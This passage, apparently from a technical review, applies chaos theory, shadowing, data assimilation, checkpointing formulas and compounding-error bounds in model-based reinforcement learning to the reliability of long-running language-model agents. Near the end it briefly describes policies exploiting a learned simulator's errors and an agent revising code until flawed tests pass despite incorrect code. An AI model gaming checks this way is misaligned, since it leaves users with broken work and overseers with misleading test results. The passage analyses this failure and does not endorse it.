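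The maximum error growth at each step can greatly overstate how fast errors grow over many steps. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies an unusual loop in which a language model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector, then produces a probability-weighted average of its possible next tokens, which becomes the next vector. Because this vector changes continuously, one can calculate derivatives and Lyapunov exponents, which measure the long-run rate of error growth, as in physics. Depending on the settings, the loop either repeats a short text or behaves chaotically. The average of the single-step maxima was positive for both kinds of loop, with medians of 2.57 per step for repeating loops and 2.98 for chaotic ones, but the median exponent of the chaotic loops was only 0.30. In a sample of 24 loops, this average had the same sign as the true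 exponent in only 13, while using blocks of 16 steps gave the right sign in 22.

### A horizon that more accuracy cannot extend

The formula for T implies that a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length. Lorenz (1969) argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that forecasts of some fluids have a finite limit however small the initial error. The atmosphere contains eddies of many sizes, and the small ones change faster than the large ones. An error in a small eddy spreads to eddies twice as large, then twice as large again, until it affects the whole weather pattern. Measuring smaller eddies adds stages to this chain, but each added stage takes less time than the one after it.

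ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives a scaling argument for the total time. Let k be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller eddies, and suppose the energy at k is proportional to k to the power −p. The time an error needs to spread to eddies twice as large is then proportional to k to the power −(3 − p)/2. Turbulence theory gives p = 5/3, so each halving of eddy size multiplies this time by 0.63. If the last stage takes a time τ, the whole chain takes

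τ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7τ,

even with infinitely many stages. If the last stage took two days, no measurement could extend the forecast beyond about five and a half. When p is 3, every stage takes equally long, and the horizon again grows with the logarithm of accuracy, so a finite limit requires p to be below 3. (In a real fluid, friction smooths out the smallest eddies and ends the chain, but far below any size that weather stations could observe.)

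Researchers dispute how well this describes real weather. The main objection, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that Lorenz combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the energy spectrum of a different kind of turbulence. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many eddies can make large-scale motion more predictable. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined sets of forecasts for two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest at the largest scales. This suggests that such forecasts may often fail because of these large errors rather than tiny ones that have spread to larger scales. If the limit exists, it applies to every forecasting method, including weather models learned from data.

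The argument shows that a growth rate measured with large errors can be far too low for small ones. It does not apply directly to an agent, because an error in the agent's text cannot be smaller than a single token. Still, a researcher who plants an obvious mistake in an agent's notes would learn little about the effect of a misplaced comma.

### Shadowing

A long simulation of a chaotic system may be worth trusting even if errors double with every circuit, partly because a computed path that has left the intended one may still be close to another correct path.

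A sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2), ... is a pseudo-orbit if each x(n+1) lies within ε of f(x(n)), the correct next state. Every computed path is a pseudo-orbit, with ε as its largest one-step error. A true path shadows a pseudo-orbit if the two stay close at every step. The true path usually has to start from a state slightly different from x(0).

Lorenz's doubling rule shows how this is possible. We can construct a true path that ends at the last computed value by working backwards, always choosing the predecessor in the same half of the interval as the computed one. The rule doubles distances, so each step backwards halves them. If the two paths are a distance d apart at one step, they are at most (d + ε)/2 apart at the step before. The distance is zero at the end, so it never exceeds ε. With 16-digit arithmetic, the true path from the original starting value is unrelated to the computed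 path after about 50 steps, but another true path stays within rounding error of the computed path for a million steps.

The shadowing lemma, which goes back to Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen, extends this to systems in which some directions stretch and others contract. It requires the system to be uniformly hyperbolic, meaning that at every state errors grow at least at a fixed rate in some directions and shrink at least at a fixed rate in all others, and the two sets of directions stay clearly apart. Then, for any chosen distance, if ε is small enough, a true path stays within that distance of the approximate one for all time. Roughly, one finds the true path by working backwards in the growing directions and forwards in the shrinking ones.

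Most chaotic systems that people simulate do not meet this condition. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987), in *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?*, showed that true paths in these systems can still stay close to computed ones for long times, though not forever. Grebogi, Hammel and colleagues (1990) describe a two-part procedure in which "containment" proves that true paths exist near the noisy path and "refinement" constructs a less noisy version of that path. One such proof shows that, for a chaotic system computed with seven-digit arithmetic, a true path stays within 0.00001 of the computed one for 426,000 steps.

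Shadowing fails where errors neither grow nor shrink. Suppose an agent carries an account balance from week to week and mistakenly adds a penny each time. After 1,000 weeks the balance is £10 too high. On every correct path the balance stays constant, so no correct path stays close to the faulty one. Shadowing can also fail if a direction that stretches errors in one part of the run contracts them in another, because then neither working forwards nor working backwards keeps the distance between the two paths small. An error can also push the state to a value that the correct rule never produces, so that the state has no correct predecessor.

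### The right path, the right statistics and the right outcome

A weather forecaster needs to predict the atmosphere's actual path, but a climate scientist needs only its statistics, such as the average rainfall in July. Lorenz remarked in 1963 that the statistics of turbulence are often regular even though its details are not. A simulation can therefore diverge from the atmosphere's actual path and still produce correct climate statistics.

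Shadowing does not guarantee this, because the true path near the computed one may be atypical. Lorenz noted, for example, that if the doubling rule starts from a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, the sequence eventually reaches exactly ½ and ends. Computers store every number as such a fraction, so with 50 binary digits every run ends within about 50 steps, while almost all true sequences go on forever. The computer makes no rounding error, but its long-run statistics are completely wrong. Yao (2010), in *Computed chaos or numerical errors*, reports a related problem with Lorenz's own equations, where the computed statistics depend on the time step.

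For most agents, the outcome matters more than the path or the statistics. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a paper on simplified simulations of large groups of agents, distinguishes the error in the final result from one-step error and accumulated error. The error in the final result is at most the accumulated error times a constant that measures how sensitive the result is. A small enough accumulated error therefore guarantees a nearly correct result, but the result may still be correct when the accumulated error is large.

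A language model answered 4,000 multiplication problems in the ordinary way, and Jones compared its accuracy on the prompts that produced chaos in the artificial loop with its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on the chaotic prompts, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for the difficulty of the problems, so chaos in the loop did not help predict whether an ordinary answer would be right once difficulty was taken into account.

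Many tasks have more than one acceptable solution. Two runs of the sales agent could choose different libraries, file names and intermediate tables and still produce the same correct monthly reports. Measured by the distance between their files, the runs would have diverged completely. This might be compared to shadowing, since a run that has left the planned route may be close to another correct one. The comparison is only an analogy, because the shadowing lemma requires a distance, a smooth update and uniform rates of stretching and contraction, and no one has established these for an agent.

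Even as an analogy, shadowing is less reassuring than it may seem, because the true path near a computed one starts from a slightly different state and so can be the correct solution to a slightly different problem. An agent that reads every date with the month first may produce reports that would be flawless for a shop whose export puts the month first, but they are wrong for this shop, however consistent they are. An agent's freedom to take another route helps only if that route still leads to what was originally requested.

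Runs that differ but reach the same verdict aren't necessarily successful. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, found 38 groups of five repeated runs in which the medical orders differed but the verdict did not. In 36 of those groups, all five runs failed.

### What would count as evidence of chaos in an agent

Language agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, but this alone is not evidence of chaos, because random sampling can be enough to cause it. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a temperature of 0 removes the deliberate randomness. In one coding agent that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined, repeated runs typically first differed at token 5 with the default temperature and at token 56 with a temperature of 0. Runs at a temperature of 0 can also start from different states. *Multi-LLM Systems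 Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found large differences between such runs, partly because each run gave its agents new names and identifiers.

A test for chaos would therefore start with two copies of an agent in the same state, make one small change to one copy, and give both the same random numbers and, wherever their actions agree, the same tool responses. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) uses this design on simple language-model loops. It estimates how fast the difference between the copies grows before it saturates, and compares the final difference with the difference between runs that use independent random numbers. The test also needs a pair with no change. If that pair separates just as fast, the experiment has measured noise in the hardware or software.

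For the agent to be chaotic, the distance between runs would have to grow exponentially. A graph of the logarithm of distance against steps should then start as a straight line with a positive slope λ, and the slope should be the same for different sizes of initial change. Making the initial change ten times smaller should delay saturation by ln 10/λ steps. If the distance instead grows by a fixed amount per step, the agent is accumulating differences with L close to 1, which is also a problem but is not chaos.

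Jones applied most of these checks to the artificial loop, starting two copies 10⁻⁶ apart and resetting them to that distance after every step to measure the average growth. Rounding noise can separate the copies even in a stable loop, but the resulting false exponent rises as the starting distance shrinks, while a real one stays the same. Jones also ran each loop again, changing only how the hardware grouped its calculations, which alters the rounding. The runs moved more than 1% apart in 190 of 192 chaotic loops, at about the step the exponents predicted, and stayed within 1% in 182 of 192 periodic loops. With the grouping fixed, all runs were identical to the last bit.

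This is good evidence of chaos in that loop, but it may not carry over to agents, whose context grows and consists of definite tokens. In two samples of 192 loops that looked chaotic over a few hundred steps, 16 in one and 49 in the other eventually became periodic, some only after tens of thousands of steps. Few agent runs are long enough to rule out such a late change.

Farid lists the growth exponent for ordinary text as still unmeasured. Exponential curves fitted the paired reasoning runs in *Chaos in reason* poorly, and most divergence in *Same Patient, Different Order* was immediate, not cumulative. The range in which exponential growth could occur is also short. The smallest difference between two transcripts is one token, so if each has 10,000 tokens, a difference that doubled at every step would reach its maximum after about 13 steps. The choice of distance measure matters too. An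 agent does not rewrite earlier tokens, so a count of differing tokens over the whole transcript can never return to zero, even if the agent has repaired every file. Comparing the files or the failing tests would be better for a coding agent.

If matched runs stay together and then separate suddenly at a single decision, the agent is sensitive to small changes, but no value of the Lyapunov exponent λ can predict when they will separate. *Chaos in reason* suggests recording the number of tokens before two runs first differ. For an agent, one could count the steps before the first different action, then check how often the two runs still end with the same result.

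## What theory says about checking, saving and restoring

Small errors in a weather model double within a few days, but forecasters have kept a usable estimate of the atmosphere for decades by regularly correcting it with new measurements. Frequent corrections can contain an error even if every step in between makes it larger. An agent can also save its state and return to it when a check fails. Engineers have worked out how often to check and save, though mostly for machines whose failures are simpler than an agent's.

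### How often to correct

Suppose a correction after every m steps multiplies the existing error by r, so that r = 0.2 removes four fifths of it. With a growth factor of L, one full cycle multiplies the error by rLᵐ, and the error stays bounded only if

r Lᵐ < 1.

With L = 1.1 and r = 0.2, this holds for intervals of up to 16 steps. With a correction every 17 steps, the error grows by about 1% per cycle.

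An error can be bounded and still be large. If each step also adds a new error ε, the error just before a correction settles at

ε (Lᵐ − 1) / ((L − 1)(1 − rLᵐ)).

For ε = 0.01, this is 0.09 with a correction every 5 steps, 0.33 with one every 10 and 4.4 with one every 16, so it is better to check well before the limit. When L is 1, any r below 1 keeps the error bounded, and the interval only determines how large it gets. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, whose model has this slower, linear growth, recommends "re-grounding" the agent in reliable information about every nine steps.

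Checks that sometimes miss the error have to come more often. Suppose each check has only a 50% chance of working. A check then multiplies the error by 0.6 on average, and the average error stays bounded only if checks are at most 5 steps apart. In a typical run, old errors still fade with checks up to 8 steps apart, because long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factors that multiply the error. With checks 6 to 8 steps apart, almost every run looks fine, so testing twenty runs might not reveal the problem. But the average error over many runs grows without limit, because in a few runs several checks in a row fail.

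A correction based on old information can also make an error worse. Suppose a correction subtracts 1.5 times the measured error at every step. With a fresh measurement, an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and dies out. If the measurement is one step old, the error swings back and forth and grows by about 22% per step. The stock-keeping agent that reorders every day while a delivery is on its way has this problem. In *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), outside code calculated delayed corrections of this kind and gave them to language-model agents. The agents could pass the corrections on, but the experiment does not show that ordinary fact-checking follows such a rule.

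*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating control programs for robots, models a process in which fixing one part can break another that was correct. The more often this happens, the higher the paper's upper limit on the error that remains after many rounds of repair.

All these bounds need a known limit on the new error per step. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, notes that no such limit is generally available for hallucination (false output that a model presents with confidence). The systems it covers use the language model in a slow supervisory role and leave fast control to conventional methods, whose stability engineers can prove.

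### How much a check has to reveal

The data-rate theorem of control theory gives the least information that any series of checks must supply. Take a quantity x that follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + v(t),

where a is above 1, u is the controller's action and v is a small disturbance. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width w. One step later the interval has width aw + d, where d is the range of the disturbance. The action u can move the interval but not narrow it. A message of R bits can narrow it, by identifying which of 2 to the power R equal parts contains x. Each step therefore multiplies the width by a/2ᴿ, and the width stays bounded only if R is greater than log₂ a.

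In the early 2000s, Nair and Evans, and separately Tatikonda and Mitter, proved versions of the theorem for systems with several quantities. The required rate is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of all growth factors above 1. For example, a system with factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step, since the direction with a factor of 0.5 shrinks and adds nothing to the rate.

The rule for periodic correction is a special case. A growth factor of 1.1 per step requires 0.1375 bits per step. Reducing the uncertainty to a fifth takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, which is enough for 16 steps (2.2 bits) but not for 17 (2.34 bits). A test that reports only pass or fail supplies at most one bit, so it would have to run at least every 7 steps. If it passes nine times out of ten, it supplies only 0.47 bits on average and would have to run at least every 3 steps. An error message that names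 the faulty line supplies more, so it may allow longer intervals between checks.

The information also has to be about the errors that grow. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves, for systems without random disturbances, that the required rate applies to information about the unstable part of the state. A formatting check on a thousand lines of code, for example, produces plenty of output, but none of it helps an agent that has misread the dates.

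When messages can arrive garbled, an average rate is not enough. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter show that Shannon's classical measure of a noisy channel's capacity does not settle whether a controller can stabilize a system over that channel. Shannon's measure allows a receiver to wait for a long message before decoding it, but an unstable error keeps growing during the wait. Sahai and Mitter's alternative, anytime capacity, also accounts for how reliably the receiver can decode within a given delay. The runs that miss several checks in a row fail for much the same reason, since the error keeps growing until a check catches it.

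The theorem assumes a linear system with known dynamics and a controller that can move the system to any state. An agent may lack that control, so it could learn exactly what is wrong and still be unable to fix it.

### Combining a forecast with observations

Weather services correct their models through data assimilation. They run the model forward for a few hours, compare the result with new measurements, and use a weighted average of the two as the next starting state. If the forecast has a typical error s and the measurement an independent error o, the best weight for the measurement is

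s²/(s² + o²).

Suppose errors double between updates and thermometers are typically off by 1 degree. In a simplified case with one quantity and an otherwise perfect model, repeated updates bring the typical forecast error to about 1.73 degrees. The best estimate then gives the thermometer 75% of the weight, so a forecast of 14 degrees and a reading of 10 produce a new starting value of 11. The typical error in the starting value stays at about 0.87 degrees for as long as the updates continue. Without measurements, ten doublings would multiply it by about a thousand.

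Weather services also use the relationships between quantities, so a pressure reading can correct their estimate of the wind, or of the pressure at a place with no instruments. Similarly, an agent that finds one wrong monthly total should treat every table from the same script as suspect.

Assigning the weights is harder for an agent than for forecasters, who estimate the errors of their models and instruments from years of comparisons. An agent rarely has such estimates for its own notes or for a test that contradicts them. An agent that always relies on the test may rewrite correct code when the test is faulty, and one that always relies on its notes never corrects the errors in them.

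### How often to save

A correction adjusts the current state, whereas a rollback discards it and continues from a checkpoint. Adaptive step-size control rolls back after every rejected step, but saving the state after every step of a large computation takes a lot of computing resources.

Let C be the time it takes to save, M the mean time between failures and T the time between checkpoints. Saving uses up a share C/T of the time. A failure destroys on average half an interval of work, and failures come every M, so they cost a share T/(2M). The total,

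C/T + T/(2M),

is smallest when both parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM).

This is the Young–Daly formula, which J. W. Young published in 1974 and J. T. Daly refined. With C = 1 minute and M = 200 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes, and saving and lost work each take 5% of the time. Halving or doubling the interval raises the total only from 10% to 12.5%, so a rough estimate of the failure rate is good enough.

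*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula in the same way for large data centers. If one machine fails every hour, a 35-day training run is interrupted about 840 times. At that failure rate, if each save pauses the work for only a second, the formula gives an optimal interval of 1.4 minutes between checkpoints.

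### Errors that nobody notices at first

The formula assumes that the computer detects every failure immediately. A crash is easy to detect, but the agent that misreads dates in its third step keeps working, and every checkpoint it saves afterwards contains the mistake. Suppose an agent saves every 20 minutes, makes an error at minute 35 and discovers it at minute 65. The checkpoints from minutes 40 and 60 contain the error, so only the one from minute 20 is safe.

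*Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) explains that keeping the two latest checkpoints is enough if detecting an error never takes longer than one checkpoint interval. With longer delays, any number of checkpoints can contain the error. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes a system that keeps a chain of checkpoints for this reason. If the error returns after a restart, the system has to try again from an older checkpoint.

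Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, prove that detection delay barely changes the best interval between checkpoints if the computer keeps every checkpoint and can tell which ones are clean. The delay adds the same amount of lost time per error, however often the computer saves. Saxena and colleagues conclude instead that when the delay is long, the interval should be slightly longer than the delay. Their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so a delay just shorter than one interval appears to waste no time. But all work done between an error and its discovery is lost, and Aupy and colleagues count it.

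Frequent saving can be dangerous when storage is limited, as it usually is. Aupy and colleagues calculate an example in which a computer makes an error about every 8.8 hours, detects it after 17.5 minutes on average and keeps its last three checkpoints. If saving takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk of losing every clean checkpoint during ten days of work is 1 in 2,617. If saving takes only one minute, the best interval drops below 35 minutes and the risk rises to about one half, because the three checkpoints cover much less time. An agent that saves after every tool call and keeps only the last few versions runs the same risk.

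Checking the state immediately before saving it removes this danger if the check is perfect. Aupy and colleagues recommend several checks per checkpoint when checking takes little time compared with saving. If checking takes much longer than saving, it can be better to save several times per check and test the old checkpoints only after finding an error. A binary search can then find the last clean checkpoint among 16 with about four checks, provided that every later one is bad.

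What counts as a clean checkpoint is less clear for an agent. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent snapshot, with every file copied correctly, can still contain a document that has failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions.

### A task of 100 steps

In the earlier example of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, 36.6% of attempts contain no mistake. If any mistake spoils the result, and the agent discovers it only at the end and then starts again, it needs 2.73 attempts on average, or 273 steps. If the agent noticed each mistake as soon as it happened and started again then, it would need 173 steps on average.

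Now suppose that a perfect check, which adds no steps, follows every tenth step, and that the agent returns to the last checkpoint when the check finds an error. A ten-step segment succeeds 90.4% of the time, so the whole task takes 100/0.904, or about 111 steps on average. This avoids more than 90% of the wasted work without making the agent more accurate.

Real checks cost something. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give the expected cost for n steps with a check every k steps, where each check costs as much as c steps and each step fails with probability ε:

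(n/k) (k + c) (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ.

With ε = 0.01, the best interval between checks is 9 or 10 steps if a check takes as long as one step, and about 20 if it takes as long as five. For small ε, the best interval is close to √(c/ε), where c is the length of a check in steps. The Young–Daly formula has an extra factor of 2 under the root because a crash destroys half an interval of work on average, whereas an agent that checks only at the end of an interval loses the whole interval after an error.

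Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, and the measured cost matched the forecast. But they used a program that could calculate the right result of each segment, and such a program is rarely available for the tasks people give to agents.

Equal intervals make sense only if all steps are equally risky and take equally long to repeat. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its end, to place a human user's checks at unequal intervals. The last step always has a check. For each earlier step, the program finds the best place for the next check, given the time the user needs to confirm the result or find and correct the first wrong step, and the time the agent needs to redo the steps after it.

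Many checks are also unreliable. Suppose the verifier in the 100-step task accepts every good ten-step segment and 10% of bad ones. An accepted segment is then wrong about 1.05% of the time, and all ten are right in about 90% of finished runs. The average run also gets slightly shorter, at 109 steps, because the agent doesn't repeat the bad segments that the verifier accepts.

Checking more often hardly improves this 90%. With the same verifier, 90.4% of finished runs are correct if it checks after every step, and 85% if it checks only at the end. More frequent checks save work, but the agent still makes about one mistake per 100 steps, and the verifier still misses one mistake in ten. Making the result more reliable requires a better verifier or a better agent. A verifier that also rejects 20% of good segments raises the number of steps to 136 and lowers the share of correct runs to 88%,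 because each extra attempt is another chance for a bad segment to pass.

A second check helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of bad segments together miss 1%, and about 99% of finished runs are correct. If both checks miss the same mistakes, the share of correct runs stays at 90%. The formulas also hold only if each retry is independent of earlier attempts, which is not true if the agent restores the cause of the mistake along with its notes.

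### Reliable results from unreliable parts

Checks are also made of parts that can fail. The mathematician John von Neumann examined how far redundancy can help in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), a set of lectures printed in 1956. He treated error as an essential part of computation, not an accident. Shannon (1958) summarizes the question as whether one can build arbitrarily large machines from parts that sometimes malfunction and still keep the overall probability of a wrong output under control.

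The basic device is a majority vote. If three independent copies of a yes-or-no signal are each wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 10%, this is 2.8%. But the part that counts the votes also fails, say with probability ε, and the error becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

Suppose the result goes through many such stages, each with three independent copies. With ε = 0.01, the error settles at about 1.03% however many stages follow. To find the highest ε at which redundancy still works, consider a signal only slightly better than a coin toss, with p = ½ − δ for a small δ. One stage multiplies δ by about 1.5(1 − 2ε). The signal gets stronger only if this factor is above 1, which requires ε to be below 1/6. With ε = 0.2, each stage reduces δ by at least a tenth until the output is no better than a coin toss.

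*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) determines the exact noise threshold for formulas built from gates with any odd number of inputs. Below such a threshold, redundancy can control errors in computations of any length.

Making three separate copies at every stage would take a huge number of parts, because each copy needs three copies of everything before it. Ten stages would take 59,049 copies of the first part. Von Neumann's solution, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires whose majority carries the signal. After each operation, a restoring stage mixes the wires and takes new majority votes, which corrects wires that carry the wrong value. According to Gacs and Reif (1988), this replaces n perfect parts with roughly n log n unreliable ones. They also note that any information stored during such a computation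 decays unless something actively maintains it. An agent's notes may also decay without active maintenance if a language model rewrites them every time the context fills up.

Zhao and colleagues analyze voting for language models. If the agent repeats each step and takes the most common answer, without checking whether it is correct, the number of attempts per step has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length. With a perfect check, the number doesn't have to grow. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. If each attempt has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, a majority vote over three attempts is wrong about 65% of the time.

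Modern agents may be able to meet the threshold of 1/6, but von Neumann's argument also requires parts that fail independently. Suppose three attempts at reading the sales export are each wrong 10% of the time, and half of those errors come from an ambiguous date format that misleads all three. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% if the errors were independent, and more attempts cannot bring the rate below 5%. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of verification in long tasks, observes that disagreement between runs often exposes a correct alternative, but that an error can go unnoticed when runs agree. Different models, data sources or methods are therefore likely to help more than additional attempts of the same kind, as long as their errors differ.

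### What going back cannot undo

A rollback repairs only what the checkpoint contains. If the agent restores its files but not its context, the wrong date format stays in the context, and the agent may write the same faulty script again. If it restores only the context, the faulty table stays on the disk. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts so the agent can use what it learned from them.

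Restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the agent has done in the outside world. Suppose each of the ten segments in the 100-step task includes a payment before its check. By the same calculation that gave 111 steps instead of 100, the agent makes about 11 payments instead of 10, because restoring a checkpoint also erases the agent's record that it has already paid. A log that survives the rollback can prevent the second payment, but it cannot reverse the first. A refund is a new action, which may fail or depend on the recipient.

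If a step can't be undone, the agent has to check it before taking it. If each of ten payments has a 1% chance of being wrong, all ten are right about 90% of the time, and a check afterwards cannot change that. A check before each payment that catches nine out of ten wrong payments raises the figure to about 99%, if the agent can correct those payments before sending them.

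## Experiments with learned simulators in model-based reinforcement learning

Model-based reinforcement learning uses a simulator learned from data to predict the effects of actions before they are taken. An agent that checks a payment before sending it needs the same kind of prediction. Researchers have measured how errors grow when the simulator takes its own predictions as input, so their experiments are a good test of the theory.

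In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state. Its return is the sum of all rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, such as 0.99, for every step into the future. Model-free methods learn only from real experience, which can take millions of steps. Model-based methods also train a dynamics model, usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The program can then train its policy on rollouts, in which each predicted state becomes an input to the next prediction.

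The network is trained on real states, but in a rollout every input after the first is its own prediction. Suppose a model of a hopping robot predicts that the foot is a centimetre below the floor. No real robot has been in that state, so the training data contain no example of what follows it, and the next prediction may show the robot flying into the air. In the basic recurrence, the one-step error ε therefore rises as the rollout moves away from the data. The policy makes this worse, because it changes during training and starts to visit states that earlier policies never reached.

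### A bound on compounding error

In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) derived an upper bound on this build-up, known as compounding error. Because outcomes can be random, they compare probability distributions instead of single states. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If a real step adds or subtracts 1 at random and the model adds or subtracts 1.1, the distance is 0.1.

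Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε for every state and action. Let e(n) be the distance between the rollout and reality after both have gone through the same n actions. To bound it, take the real state after n − 1 steps and apply the model to it once. The result is at most ε away from the true next state. It is at most L e(n−1) away from the rollout, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Adding the two distances gives the basic recurrence again, and therefore

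e(n) ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

The same argument works if we apply the real system once to the model's predicted state. It gives the same formula with the real system's Lipschitz constant, so Asadi and colleagues use whichever constant is smaller. With the model's constant, predictions need to be accurate only at states the real system visits, which training data can cover. But with the real system's constant, they need to be accurate at the states the rollout reaches, including the one with the foot below the floor, so a stable real system doesn't guarantee a stable rollout.

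The bound is tight for deterministic linear models but can be very loose for others, because L is the largest factor by which a single step can multiply the distance between any two states. In a grid of cells with walls, a step to the right usually leaves the distance between two positions unchanged. But if a wall blocks the move from one of two neighbouring positions, only the other position changes, and the distance goes from 1 to 2. L is therefore 2, and the bound after ten steps is 1,023 times the one-step error, even if walls rarely affect movement. However, the true error can exceed a bound calculated from test data, because no finite data set can show that ε holds for every state and action.

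Asadi and colleagues also bound the error in the predicted return. It is proportional to

γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 11 times higher for L = 1 than for L = 0.9, and no finite limit exists once L reaches about 1.01. Their analysis fixes the actions in advance, but a policy that reacts to the state can make errors grow or shrink. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound of the same form that uses the growth factor of the policy and the model combined.

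### Short rollouts from real states

A policy can be trained in a learned model without simulating a whole task. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started many short rollouts from states already visited in the real system. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), became the standard baseline for later work.

They first calculated how far a policy's real return can fall below its return in the model when rollouts run for the whole task. Let ε_m be the model's error per step, ε_π the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and r the largest possible reward. The shortfall is at most

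2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ).

The square appears because an error at one step affects the rewards of all later steps. With γ = 0.99, r = 1, an unchanged policy and a model error of 1%, the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so the guarantee rules out no possible shortfall.

For rollouts of k steps that branch off from real states, the limit is

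2r [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m′/(1 − γ)],

where ε_m′ is the model's error under the new policy. The parts with ε_π arise because an older policy chose the starting states, and they shrink as rollouts get longer. The part with ε_m′ comes from the model and grows. Comparing k with k + 1 shows that one more step improves the guarantee as long as

γᵏ ε_π > ε_m′.

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If the error is above 0.1, using the model does not help.

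A model's error under a new policy is hard to know in advance. When Janner and colleagues assumed the worst-case error, ε_m + 2ε_π, the formula always gave a rollout length of zero. They then measured the error as the policy changed and found that it rose more slowly for models trained on more data. This gave them a reason to use the model, but it did not determine how long the rollouts should be.

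"When to Trust Your Model" tested model-based policy optimization (MBPO) on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that stands in for the real system in most of this research. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC, the model-free method it builds on, did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The learned model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet these trained worse policies than shorter ones did, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful.

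### Policies that exploit the model's errors

Training a policy inside an imperfect model also favors actions whose rewards the model overestimates, a problem called model exploitation. Suppose 100 plans are equally good in reality, and the model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will on average seem about 2.5 better than it is. Similarly, if a simulated robot gains speed whenever its foot passes through the floor, training will teach it to make that movement. The model's error on the actions such a policy prefers can therefore be much larger than its average error on ordinary data.

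To counter this, MBPO uses an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different sample of the same data. It picks one at random for each step of a rollout, so a policy cannot rely on any single network's mistakes. On Hopper, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. Janner and colleagues think short rollouts helped because they give the policy less room to exploit the model's errors.

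A similar problem can arise when an agent revises code until its own tests pass. If the tests have a gap, the agent may, after enough revisions, produce incorrect code that passes them.

### Stable and unstable systems

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, examined what makes rollouts fail by varying one property at a time. Their simplest system has a state s of three numbers and follows

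s(t+1) = A s(t) + B a(t) + noise,

where a(t) is a random action. All eigenvalues of the matrix A equal a chosen number ρ, so differences between states eventually die out if ρ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For each setting, they trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100.

The results fit the recurrence well. In stable systems the error levelled off after a short time. It rose quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. More noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster with the length of the rollout. Enlarging the state from 3 numbers to 81 made errors compound much faster when A could amplify more, but not when A's magnitude was capped. Network depth, layer size and the amount of training data had little effect in this system.

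Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the error levels off when predictions are already useless for control. They drew a new matrix B for every trajectory, so no model could learn what the actions did, and setting B to zero cut the error about a hundredfold. A model that always predicted zero did about as well as the networks. Its growth factor is 0 because it ignores its input, and its error stays bounded only because the system itself stays near zero.

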